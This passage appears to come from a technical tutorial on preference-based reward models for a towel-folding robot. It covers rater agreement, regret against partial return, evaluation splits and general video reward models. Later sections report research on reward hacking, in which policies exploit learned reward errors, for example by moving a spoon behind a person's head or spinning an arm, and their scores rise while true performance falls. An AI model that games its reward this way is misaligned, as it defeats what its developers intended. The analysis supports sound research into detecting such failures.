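This gives 0.90 for two raters and 0.97 for eight. A ninth would add only 0.003. *Eval-Actions* (2026) reports even higher reliability from ten experts who scored robot episodes from 1 to 10. Reliability was 0.88 for one expert and 0.99 for the average of all ten, where 1 would mean no disagreement between raters.

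These numbers are encouraging about random error, but they are of limited use to the towel developers for close comparisons. In *BOT-Scale*, 63% of the videos showed successes and the rest showed failures, and raters agree on a ranking more easily when quality varies this widely. The Spearman–Brown formula also counts errors the raters share as real differences between videos. If eight people were all misled by the apparent grasp, their average rating would be very reliable but wrong.

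### Simulated raters

Researchers have often studied rater error without any raters. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark in which programs stand in for people. Each program, called a simulated teacher, knows the task's true reward and uses it to compare two clips. One teacher, the "Oracle", always chooses the clip with the higher total reward. Each of the others departs from the Oracle in one way:

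| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Stoc | Chooses at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it errs most often on close pairs |
| Mistake | Gives the opposite answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Refuses to answer if both clips earn too little reward |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step only 0.9 times the weight of the step after it |

Under the Myopic setting, an event 20 steps before the end of a clip counts about 12% as much as the same event at the end. This imitates a rater who mostly remembers how a clip ended.

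Lee and colleagues used these teachers to train agents on two simulated walking tasks and two simulated arm tasks, with two training methods and ten runs each. Both methods learned fairly efficiently from the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc, the two that can give wrong answers. Two Mistake teachers would agree on 82% of pairs, the same rate as the invented towel raters, so raters can agree fairly often and still make enough errors to harm training. On a hard task with a four-legged robot, ties and skipped questions were more useful than the Oracle's perfect answers, which is another argument against forcing raters to choose.

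The benchmark could vary one fault at a time and measure the result exactly, which nobody can do with people. But the Mistake teacher's errors are independent, and all of the teachers have access to the true reward, so none of them could mistake a hand in front of an object for a grasp. They also all judge clips by the reward collected within them, whereas later experiments suggest that people often judge by something else.

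### Which question the raters answered

A rater asked which towel clip is better may choose the one in which the arm achieved more (the partial-return reading from the previous section) or the one in which it made better decisions given its starting state (the regret reading). Raters who read the question differently can disagree without anyone making a mistake, and collecting more answers will not remove that disagreement.

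Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret as a better description of what people do. For a clip A, they define it as

$$\text{regret}(A) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

$V^*(s_t)$ is again the expected future reward from state $s_t$ under the best possible policy, and $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the expected future reward if the robot first takes action $a_t$ and then acts as well as possible. The difference is the expected reward lost by taking $a_t$ instead of the best action. A clip without mistakes has zero regret, even if it achieves little. The probability of preferring A to B follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with $\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A)$ in place of $R(A) - R(B)$.

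Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference between partial return and regret with two clips of a fast car. In the first, the car heads straight for a brick wall, and the clip stops just before the unavoidable crash. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Suppose, using invented values, that a scrape loses 1 point and a crash loses 10. The first car loses nothing within its clip, so its partial return is 0. The second car's is −1, so a rater who judges by partial return should prefer the first clip about 73% of the time. But the first car started safe and ended facing a 10-point loss, so its regret is 10. The second car did the best it could, so its regret is 0, and a rater who judges by regret should almost always prefer the second clip. A towel clip that stops just as a corner slips from the gripper would create the same conflict.

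To test whether partial return or regret better describes people's preferences, the researchers had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compare short clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and took a small penalty for most moves. The workers learned these rules, drove the van themselves and then judged 40 to 50 pairs each. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 workers. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, which correspond to giving the actual answer a typical probability of 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret described the answers better, but much of what people did remained unexplained. Reward functions learned with the regret formula also led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few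 answers to learn from, though both formulas did well with larger sets.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but developers fit the partial-return formula, as the towel developers plan to. The fitted function then estimates each action's "advantage" (the negative of its regret) instead of its reward. A perfect action gets zero wherever it occurs, so a flawless final fold scores no higher than a flawless first grasp. On 20-second clips, the total would reflect how many mistakes the arm made, but not necessarily how much of the towel it folded.

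Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the same kind of grid task in their experiments on steering raters towards a target reading. They randomly assigned participants to a control group or to a group they tried to influence. The percentages show how often participants chose the clip that the target reading favours.

| What the researchers changed | Target reading | People (influenced / control) | Control group | Influenced group |
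|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's calculated value | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displayed each clip's calculated value | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Trained people on the same task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Trained people on the same task | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Trained people, then gave them a new task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
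| Trained people, then gave them a new task | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Reworded the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In every experiment in the table, the control group's answers fitted regret better than partial return. The towel raters' answers may also fit regret better if the developers ask them only which clip is better.

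Training people to compare clips by partial return carried over to a new task, but training them to use regret did not. The regret group found it harder to concentrate than the partial return group (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale of difficulty) and felt less able to work out the quantity they had been taught. Yet they agreed more strongly that the clip their rule favoured was the better one (6.6 against 4.8 out of 7). The problem seems to have been calculating regret, since untrained people already leaned towards it.

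Rewording the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people about ten percentage points towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no reliable difference. In another version, where chance affected where the vehicle went, a question meant to favour change in expected return moved people significantly towards regret instead.

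Answers from people trained to follow the partial return formula still often produced poor reward functions, apparently because the randomly chosen pairs included too few clips that ended early. Adding 50 artificial comparisons with such clips improved the results.

Most of these groups had only nine or ten people, and all of the participants learned the true reward before they began, which towel raters cannot do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say the methods still need testing in robotics. They also suggest collecting separate sets of answers based on partial return and on regret, because each set contains information the other lacks. In the case of a lottery, answers based on partial return show that winning is better than losing, while answers based on regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

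The towel developers could therefore ask two questions about a few dozen pairs, which clip leaves the towel in a better state and which arm handled its towel better given how the towel started. Different questions can produce different winners. In *HandWorldBench*, people judged the same pairs of generated videos on visual quality and on overall performance, and chose different winners in 801 of the 2,069 pairs where both answers were decisive (38.7%). If the towel answers differ nearly as often, the developers will have to decide, before fitting their reward model, which question's answers it should predict.

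## Building a reward model from the comparisons and testing it

The developers can fit their reward model once they know which question's answers it should predict. They still use the Bradley–Terry formula and the cross-entropy loss, but these leave several choices open, which matter because there are only 600 answers.

### Fitting the model

The developers must first decide what information the model receives. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to make simulated robot hands move more like human ones. Their reward model received only a hand's 24 joint positions and 20 joint commands over eight consecutive time steps, about a third of a second. Because this input contains nothing about the object, the same model could score a hand opening a bottle or catching a ball. Such input would be of little use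 for towels, since an arm can make almost the same movements over a straight fold and a crooked one, so the towel model needs images. Six hundred answers are too few to teach a network to interpret images from scratch, so it makes sense to start with a network already trained on a large collection of videos and fit only a small part of it to the comparisons.

Even a small network can memorise 600 answers. The one that Ding and colleagues used has about 776,000 adjustable weights, and they collected 1,000 comparisons per round. The loss function encourages memorisation too. Once a model puts every pair in the fitting data in the right order, doubling all its scores lowers the loss further, so training drives it towards extreme confidence. Regularisation counteracts this, usually by adding a penalty for large weights $w_j$:

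$$\text{total} = \text{loss}(\hat r) + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2$$

A larger $\lambda$ keeps the weights smaller and the predicted probabilities closer to 50%. The developers can try several values and keep the one with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons. They then need a separate set of comparisons for the final test, because they chose $\lambda$ to suit the first set.

The model should also allow for slips, as Christiano and colleagues did by assuming that some answers are random. If their share is $\varepsilon$, the predicted probability becomes

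$$\hat P'(A \succ B) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\hat P(A \succ B) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, no answer can add more than 3.0 to the loss, so a few wrong key presses distort the scores less. The developers can set $\varepsilon$ to twice the share of obvious known-answer pairs that their raters get wrong.

A group of several reward models, known as an ensemble, is useful for scoring as well as for choosing pairs. The developers could fit five, each with different starting weights and a different random sample of the fitting comparisons. Each model has its own scale, so the developers should rescale the scores to the same average and spread on a common set of clips before averaging them across models. If the five models disagree about a P3 clip, the developers should not rely on its score. Agreement is less informative, because all five learned from the same raters and the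 same two policies and could make the same mistakes.

### Holding out policies and towels

The developers need to measure the model's accuracy on comparisons they did not use to fit it. Setting some data aside at random can be misleading when the samples overlap. Ding and colleagues cut each video's record into overlapping windows of eight time steps, which turned 1,000 comparisons into between 100,000 and 200,000 training samples. A 100-step attempt yields 93 windows, and neighbouring windows share seven of their eight steps. Holding out a random tenth of these samples would leave nearly every test sample with an almost identical one in the fitting data.

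The towel data have the same problem on a smaller scale. One clip may appear in several comparisons, and two clips may come from the same rollout. All the material from a rollout should therefore go on one side of the split. The 200 randomly drawn test pairs from earlier are a fair test only if the model was not trained on other parts of the same rollouts.

Even a clean random split tests the model only on more behaviour from P1 and P2. To test how it might handle a new policy such as P3, the developers should hold out a whole policy. They can fit the model only to pairs of P1 clips, then test it on pairs from P2. Suppose it predicts 84% of the answers on unused P1 pairs but only 71% on P2 pairs (invented figures). The 13-point drop gives some idea of how far accuracy might fall on P3, although P3 could differ from P2 more than P2 differed from P1. If the developers saved other checkpoints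 during training, they can hold out each of these in turn.

They should also hold out a type of towel, such as all the bath towels, since P3 may have to fold towels that the earlier policies never handled. The hardest test changes both the policy and the towel, with P1 folding hand towels in the fitting data and P2 folding bath towels in the test data. These splits leave little data for fitting, but once the developers know how well the method transfers, they can refit the model to all the answers except the final test set.

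Wan and colleagues report that the same automatic judge's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between real recordings and videos that a world model had generated of the same tasks.

The test should also show whether the model has merely learned to recognise P2, for instance by the lighting. Suppose raters choose P2's clip in 70% of mixed pairs. A rule that always favours P2 would then be right on 70% of those pairs. The developers should compare their model with this rule and report its accuracy on same-policy pairs separately.

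### Being right about clips and wrong about policies

The developers ultimately want to know which policy is better, and a model that is more accurate about clips can be less reliable about policies. In an invented case, raters would prefer policy B's clip to policy A's in 60% of pairs. One reward model gets 35% of pairs wrong at random. It gives B the win when it is right about a pair that B won or wrong about a pair that A won:

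$$0.60 \times 0.65 + 0.40 \times 0.35 = 0.53$$

B still ranks above A. Another reward model gets only 12% of pairs wrong, but B should have won all of those pairs. Its estimate of B's win rate is therefore $60 - 12 = 48\%$, which puts A first.

To see why, let $w$ be B's true win rate, $a$ the share of B's wins that the model gives to A, and $b$ the share of A's wins that it gives to B. The reported win rate is

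$$w' = w(1-a) + (1-w)b$$

If both error rates equal $e$, this becomes

$$w' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Random errors shrink B's lead, here from 10 points to 3, but can't reverse it unless the model is wrong more than half the time. Distinguishing the smaller lead from an even split takes more data, nearly 1,100 independent pairs for a 53% win rate compared with about 100 for 60%. Scoring the extra pairs takes almost no effort, but the robot has to perform the extra rollouts.

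More data won't correct one-sided errors. Suppose P1 and P2 mostly paused when they had lost hold of a corner of the towel, so the model learned to give pauses low scores. If P3 pauses to smooth the towel before each fold, the model will underrate it across many clips. The developers should therefore report $a$ and $b$ separately when they test on a held-out policy, instead of only the overall accuracy.

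Researchers also need more policies to test whether a reward model ranks them correctly, because a model that guesses has a 50% chance of ordering two policies correctly, however many clips there are of each. Ding and colleagues ran an early test on ten sets of policies. They collected 25 attempts from each set and asked people to compare randomly paired videos. Each set's human preference score was the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost, excluding "not sure" answers. They plotted these scores beside the reward model's average scores for two tasks and found the two broadly consistent, but did not report a correlation coefficient.

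This is weak evidence for a case like P3. The reward model seems to have learned from the same policies that it then scored. The choice of tasks may also have helped, since an appendix explains that the researchers dropped tasks such as swinging a cup when the model and the raters did not match. (The main text instead attributes this to the tasks being too difficult.)

Their later results are more informative about new behaviour. After four rounds of collecting preferences and retraining, they used the reward model to adjust policies for four tasks outside its training data. Raters preferred the adjusted policies in 24.9% of comparisons and the originals in 13.0%, and were unsure about the rest. Some of what the model had learned carried over to these new tasks. But on the 17 tasks used for training, raters preferred the adjusted policies by 35.7% to 13.4% while the average success rate fell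 from 55% to 47%. The raters were judging how human-like the movements looked, so a reward model that predicted their answers perfectly could still favour a policy that completes fewer tasks.

### General video reward models

The developers could use a model already trained on videos of many robots instead of fitting one from scratch. Three examples from 2026 are Robometer, RoboReward and TOPReward. All three judge a video against a written instruction, such as "fold the towel", using a vision-language model, which is a network that takes images and text and produces text.

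Robometer predicts how much of the task is complete in each frame, whether the robot has succeeded, and which of two videos is better. Its training set has too many videos for people to compare by hand, so Liang and colleagues constructed most of the comparisons automatically. They paired a successful attempt with a failed one, a video that matches the instruction with one of another task, or a normal video with a version that runs partly backwards. They also reduced each video to eight frames so that the model could not use length as a clue. These pairs would not teach the model which of two successful folds is neater.

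RoboReward gives each video a score from 1 to 5. Its training data contain about 45,000 recordings, and some of the failure examples pair a successful video with a new instruction that it does not fulfil. *RoboReward* (2026) also introduces a benchmark of about 2,800 test examples with labels that people have checked. The larger version of RoboReward had the best overall accuracy of the 22 models tested on it. Wan and colleagues note that the benchmark's reported agreement is lower than that of three comparable resources.

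TOPReward needs no additional training. Its reward is the probability that an existing vision-language model assigns to the answer "true" when prompted to judge whether the video completes the task. According to Wan and colleagues, TOPReward's benchmark covers 130 tasks on four types of robot and measures agreement with human judgments.

Liang and colleagues compared all three on new recordings from three universities, using two measures that run from −1 to 1. The first is the correlation between the reward and time in successful videos. The second, Kendall's tau, measures how well the model orders failed, suboptimal and successful attempts at the same task. It is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so without ties a value of 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order.

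| Model | Robot data used in training | Correlation with time | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | Over 1 million recordings | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | About 45,000 recordings | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| RoboReward, larger version | About 45,000 recordings | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| TOPReward | None added | 0.40 | 0.13 |

The correlation with time is a poor guide to whether a model can judge quality, since a clock would score a perfect 1. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer only to predict progress on successful recordings, the correlation was still 0.93, but Kendall's tau, which measures ordering, was just 0.31. Tau is more useful, although it does not show whether a model can rank two successful attempts as people would. The test itself is also somewhat uncertain, since the paper gives its size as both 976 and 571 recordings, and Robometer's tau as both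 0.64 and 0.66.

Liang and colleagues tested whether reward models could detect failures in 100 attempts at seven tasks, including towel folding. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of failures a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. Robometer averaged 0.81 but scored only 0.58 on towel folding, its worst task, and the smaller version of RoboReward scored 0.40 on the same task. These figures are imprecise because each task had only about 14 attempts, but they give the towel developers little reason to use either model without further training.

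Fine-tuning, or continuing a model's training on data from the new setting, may help. On a set of robot failures and corrections, it raised Robometer's Kendall's tau from 0.44 to 0.80. Fine-tuning the underlying vision-language model in the same way gave a tau of only 0.10, so most of the benefit seems to depend on the earlier robot training. But that dataset contained about 11,000 recordings, many more than the towel developers have. They could fine-tune Robometer on their fitting comparisons and see whether it beats their own small model on the held-out policy. They should not use RoboArena to choose between Robometer and RoboReward, since both models' training data included RoboArena recordings.

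### A test against human judgments

*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) tested three other reward models on RoboArena videos. ReWiND is a network trained on successful demonstrations and artificially altered versions of them. GVL prompts a general vision-language model, here GPT-5, to assign a reward to each frame of a video, with the frames in shuffled order. Robo-Dopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned to predict progress, and it also receives a picture of the finished task.

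The test covered 723 tasks, each with two to six rollouts that a human evaluator had scored. Tian and colleagues added up each model's rewards for a rollout, then checked whether the totals ranked each pair of rollouts the same way as the human scores. On the 427 pick-and-place tasks, accuracy ranged from 0.72 to 0.77 across the three models, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Accuracy fell to the low-to-mid 0.6s for turning objects and pouring, and to between 0.52 and 0.62 for the 47 tool-use tasks, such as wiping a whiteboard.

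The drop is probably real, but its size is uncertain. If each tool-use task supplied one independent pair, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way. Some tasks supplied more pairs, which should narrow the margin. Noisier human scores may also explain some of the drop, since they would lower the accuracy of even a perfect model.

The test was easier in one respect than the one the towel developers face, because it excluded pairs of attempts with equal human scores. Evaluators often preferred one attempt in such a pair, and choosing between two finished towels requires the same sort of judgment.

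Tian and colleagues also argue that the models systematically give bad behaviour too much reward. The accuracy figures cannot establish this, because adding 20 points to every rollout would leave the order unchanged. Their support comes from two example videos. In one, a robot pouring nuts from a red cup onto a plate spilled some outside it, yet the rewards from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. In the other, which the researchers recorded on their own robot, the robot was told to lift a lid with two hands and put it down without hitting a bowl. It hit the bowl with the lid, but all three models gave high rewards. Both robots were making visible progress towards the goal when they made the mistake, which suggests that the models were mainly measuring progress.

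### Do failure videos help?

The researchers blame a shortage of failures in the training data and call for large public collections of bad robot behaviour. To support this, they added failure examples to GVL's prompt, which required no retraining. They tried three versions:

| Added to the prompt | Effect on ordering accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written descriptions of common failures, summarised from the evaluators' comments | Little or none |
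| The descriptions and frames from failed attempts | About 8% better on simple tasks such as pick-and-place; no improvement on complex ones |
| The descriptions, the frames and a reward for every time step | About 10% better even on tool use and pouring |

RoboArena has no rewards for individual time steps, so the researchers used GVL to generate them. For each pair of rollouts, they ran GVL ten times and kept a set of rewards that agreed with the human preference. They then used the rewards for the less-preferred rollout as the example in the prompt. This selection ensures that the rewards rank the pair as the evaluator did, but not that they are assigned to the right time steps. At least one of ten independent attempts would match the evaluator 99.9% of the time even if GVL ordered the pair at random.

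The strongest alternative explanation is therefore that GVL improved because it received human judgments about the task it was scoring. Failure videos alone did not help with the hard tasks, and performance on them improved only when the researchers added rewards selected to match human preferences. Successful examples with rewards selected in the same way might have helped as much, but the paper describes no such control. It also does not state that the researchers excluded the example rollouts from the test. If they did not, some prompts contained part of the answer. For Robo-Dopamine, they did exclude the rollout that supplied the picture of the finished task.

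A fairer experiment would use separate rollouts for the examples and the test, and compare equal numbers of failures and successes with equally detailed labels. It should also include failures from other tasks, because the call for large public datasets assumes that a model can learn from one robot's mistakes to recognise another's. The experiment with GVL used examples from the same task, so it provides little evidence for that assumption.

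Liang and colleagues offer more direct support, because they changed the training data instead of the prompt. On the recordings from the three universities, training Robometer on comparisons without any failed attempts raised Kendall's tau from 0.31 to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it further, to 0.64. In a simulated version of the experiment, adding failures raised tau from 0.74 to 0.92, but the researchers added 1,929 failed attempts to 1,709 successful ones, which more than doubled the data. They did not test the effect of adding the same number of successes instead.

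Failures may still help, and the towel developers should keep theirs. But if the alternative explanation is right, they will gain more from asking raters about a few dozen of their own failed and untidy folds than from adding a large collection of unrated failures by other robots.

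## Why a reward model fitted to old clips can misjudge a new policy

A reward model can predict almost every answer about P1 and P2 and still be wrong about P3. One possible cause is distribution shift. If P3 does things that the old clips do not show, the old answers give little guidance on how to score them. This can happen with any new policy, even one trained only on extra demonstrations. The other cause, over-optimisation, arises only when the developers use the model's scores to train or select the policy. This favours behaviour with high scores, including behaviour that the model scores highly by mistake.

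Distribution shift can make the model overrate or underrate P3, while over-optimisation makes it overrate P3, because training steers the policy away from behaviour with low scores, whether or not those scores are accurate.

### Two scores that fit the same answers

In an invented example, the gripper touches the towel for exactly four seconds per fold in every old clip. One reward model could count the folds, and another could divide the seconds of contact by four. The two models would agree on the score of each old clip, so they would predict the same probabilities for the answers and have the same loss.

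P3 does not follow the pattern. In one clip it makes a single fold but touches the towel for 16 seconds, and in another it makes three quick folds but touches it for only six.

| Clip (invented) | Folds | Contact | Score from counting folds | Score from contact divided by four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | 2 | 8 s | 2 | 2 |
| P3, slow | 1 | 16 s | 1 | 4 |
| P3, quick | 3 | 6 s | 3 | 1.5 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the slow P3 clip has a 27% chance of beating the P2 clip if raters care about folds and an 88% chance if they care about contact. We cannot tell from the old data which is right. Most people would guess folds, but they would be relying on their knowledge of what towels are for, not on the data. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would not help if every clip followed the same pattern, but a few comparisons involving the slow P3 clip would help a great deal.

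The fitting procedure has to pick a score anyway, and it may do so for an irrelevant reason. Let the score be $a$ times the number of folds plus $b$ times the seconds of contact. Any values with $a + 4b = 1$ reproduce the scores in the P2 row. Among these, the regularisation penalty from the previous section, $a^2 + b^2$, is smallest at $a = 1/17$ and $b = 4/17$, which gives the slow P3 clip

$$\frac{1}{17} \times 1 + \frac{4}{17} \times 16 = 3.82$$

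If the developers had recorded contact in minutes instead of seconds, the same procedure would have given that clip a score of 1.01. A network that takes images as input has no such obvious units, but its design and earlier training also favour some explanations over others, and it is much harder for the developers to tell which ones.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem "reward confusion" and compares it with a known failure in the video game CoinRun. Agents trained with the coin always on the right can learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin, because both behaviors earn the same reward until the coin is moved.

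### How optimisation finds the errors

Suppose developers generate many candidate behaviours and keep the one with the highest score. For most candidates, the score is true quality plus an error, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. But one candidate in 1,000, like an arm that grips the towel and never folds it, has a true quality of −1 and a score of 10.

| Candidates searched | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
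|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | −1.0 |

At first, searching more candidates finds better behaviour, although the score exaggerates the improvement. A candidate can come first through quality or luck, and half of an ordinary winner's score is error. A search of 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one exception, which then gets the top score, so the winning score keeps rising while the winner's true quality falls.

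Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the policy in whatever direction raises the score, so it can find errors in the reward model that random sampling would almost never find. Choosing the best of 50 saved checkpoints by score optimises much less strongly, but it still favours checkpoints whose scores are too high.

### Early experiments with games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues normally collected comparisons throughout training, but in one variant they collected them only at the start. A program made the comparisons using the task's true reward, so rater error did not affect the results. They averaged five runs on each simulated robot task, with 700 comparisons per run, and three runs on each Atari game, with roughly 5,500 comparisons per run. The agents trained only on early comparisons did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them,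 and the rallies repeated the same sequence of shots endlessly.

The researchers attribute this to the agent's behaviour changing during training, so that a model fitted to the early clips captured only part of the true reward. The towel developers could have a similar problem if most of their clips show dropped towels. Their model might learn that dropping a towel is bad but learn little about folding. An arm that held on to the towel indefinitely would then score well.

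Clips from a successful policy may not solve the problem with the early Pong clips, which showed unskilled play. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games using human demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons collected as the agents improved. They then froze the reward model from the best run on each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the reward model's total rose during training while the game score collapsed.

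These reward models had already learned from successful play, so a lack of good examples cannot fully explain the failures. The new agents found other behaviour that the models mistakenly scored highly. During the original runs, new answers could correct such a mistake once the behaviour became common, but a frozen model stayed wrong. The towel developers' 600 answers are also frozen. Still, six of the nine games showed no comparable collapse, so a frozen reward model does not always fail.

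A program supplied most of the answers in these experiments too, but Ibarz and colleagues also used human annotators. The annotators tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. They meant to encourage the agent, but their preferences trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless movements. Towel raters who favour clips of an arm reaching for a corner might likewise train the arm to keep reaching.

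### High accuracy and bad policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed study of the problem on simulated robots. Causal confusion means relying on a feature that merely accompanies the real cause of a preference. The researchers made a skilled policy act at random between 0% and 100% of the time, which produced 324 attempts of widely varying quality. They compared all 52,326 possible pairs, using the true reward to decide each winner. They then fitted a reward model to these comparisons, tested it on 1,770 pairs of separate attempts, and trained a new policy on it for a million steps.

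| Simulated task | Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | Success of policy trained on reward model | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an arm's tip to a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching a person's itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the old clips of the feeding task, the spoon almost always approached the face from the front. The reward model learned to favour a lower signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, instead of a smaller distance. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the new policy moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the target task, fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward, and the new policy folded up its arm and spun.

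Anyone who used the reward models to answer the towel developers' question, which of two policies is better, would also have been wrong in all three tasks. The models gave the policy trained on them a higher total than the policy trained on the true reward, which was far better. For the arm with a target, the model's totals for the two policies were 45.0 and 3.4, while the true rewards were −42.7 and −5.6.

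More data helped the feeding policy much more than the scratching policy. With 780 comparisons, close to the towel developers' 600, the feeding policy succeeded in 5.7% of attempts, and with 67 times as many it succeeded in 60.3%. The same increase raised the scratching policy's success rate only from 0% to 1.3%. However, the 780 comparisons came from 40 attempts, so 600 comparisons of many different towel clips might contain more variety.

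Tien and colleagues tried an artificial teacher that mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. Test accuracy stayed high, but the resulting policies were much worse. For the feeding task, they also measured the distance between the learned reward and the true one, where zero means equivalent. On the behaviour used for fitting, the model with noisy answers was slightly closer to the true reward than the model with perfect answers (0.136 against 0.165), so a test on old clips would have favoured it. On behaviour that the new policies visited, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130).

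Missing information mattered even more. When the feeding reward model could not observe the food, the new policy brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4% of the time. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same limited view, so the failure came from what the reward model could not observe rather than from the policy's own view. A towel-folding arm may likewise fold well using one camera while its reward model needs a second one to detect the creases.

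These networks took lists of positions and speeds as input instead of videos, and the preference labels came from a known reward, so the percentages may not apply to towel folding. The mechanism probably does, because videos contain many more features that could happen to accompany a good fold.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) describes a less obvious problem with coverage. The researchers varied how much a simulated runner practised between rounds of comparisons, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. More practice produced a better runner, but the resulting reward model was worse at training new runners. With eight million steps of practice, most clips showed good running, while with one million they ranged from bad to good. The researchers suspect that the clips from the longer practice contained too little information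 about how to get from bad running to good. This is another reason for the towel developers to keep their clips of failed folds. However, extra practice had no such effect in a small artificial world with two rooms.

### How far optimisation can go

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, cited in a survey by Wan and colleagues, established a scaling law for how far training can optimise a language model against a reward model before performance on the true objective starts to fall. Developers could use such a law to stop training before the decline. Another study cited in the survey found that scores from weak automatic judges show gains that an independent group of judges does not confirm, and that the gap widens as training continues.

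Wan and colleagues, who searched the literature through early July 2026, call the corresponding question for learned judges of robot behaviour "largely undeveloped". Developers of individual reward models report how well their own model resists exploitation, but Wan and colleagues found no shared benchmark that tests every model on the same candidates to measure how easily it can be exploited. The simulated arms show that a robot policy can exploit a reward model, but not how many rounds of training a video-based model for towels could withstand.

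The number would probably depend on the task, the reward model and the training method. Even a good measurement on another robot would give the towel developers only a rough idea of when to stop, so they would still have to check their own model.

### Margins that stop being valid

Retraining can also invalidate a margin of error that was correct for the old policies. Suppose the developers convert the reward model's score into a predicted fold quality from 0 to 10, and an operator measures the actual quality of 100 towels folded by P1 and P2. If the prediction is within 0.8 points for 90 of them (all numbers are invented), the developers can expect later predictions for these policies to be within 0.8 points of the true value about 90% of the time. This is the basic idea of conformal prediction.

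The method assumes that the later towels come from the same pool as the measured ones, but P3's towels do not. If P3 gets its scores through long contact, the predictions may be wrong by several points, but the calculated margin will still be 0.8.

Even without a new policy, the margin becomes unreliable if the developers use it only for the highest-scoring clips, because a disproportionate number of those clips are overrated, as the winners were in the search example. Measuring some of P3's towels would give a new margin for P3, but Wan and colleagues point out that such a correction stops being valid after the next round of training. Some methods update the margin continuously, but they guarantee the stated coverage only in the long run, not for the one policy the developers have to decide about.

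### Comparing errors at the first and last checkpoints

The most direct check is whether the reward model makes more mistakes as training proceeds. If the developers trained P3 against the model, starting from P2, and saved checkpoints, they can ask raters to judge some clips from the first and last checkpoints, then compare the model's error rates on the two sets.

In a hypothetical example, the reward model gets 16 of 100 pairs wrong at the first checkpoint and 34 of 100 wrong at the last. If the pairs are independent, the increase is 18 percentage points, plus or minus about 12. With only 30 pairs from each checkpoint, the margin would be about 21 points, and the developers could not rule out that the error rate had stayed the same. A small set of new answers is therefore enough to detect a large increase in errors, but a few dozen may be too few.

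The pairs also need to be equally easy for the raters. Suppose the reward model is right on 90% of pairs at both checkpoints, but the last checkpoint folds so well that the choices are closer and the raters' own error rate rises from 5% to 20%. The model will then disagree with raters on 14% of the early pairs and 26% of the late ones, even though it is just as accurate. Repeating some pairs at each stage, as the developers did for the original answers, would reveal the rise in rater error.

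Comparing clips only within each checkpoint can miss the most important error. If the reward model adds two undeserved points to every clip from the last checkpoint, it will still rank those clips correctly against each other. Some pairs should therefore contain clips from two different checkpoints, so the developers can count the errors in each direction, as in the test on a held-out policy.

To find out which cause is responsible for a higher error rate, the developers could train a second policy on the same new demonstrations without using the reward model. If the reward model is just as inaccurate about that policy, distribution shift is enough to explain the errors. If it makes many more errors on the policy trained against it, over-optimisation is the more likely cause.

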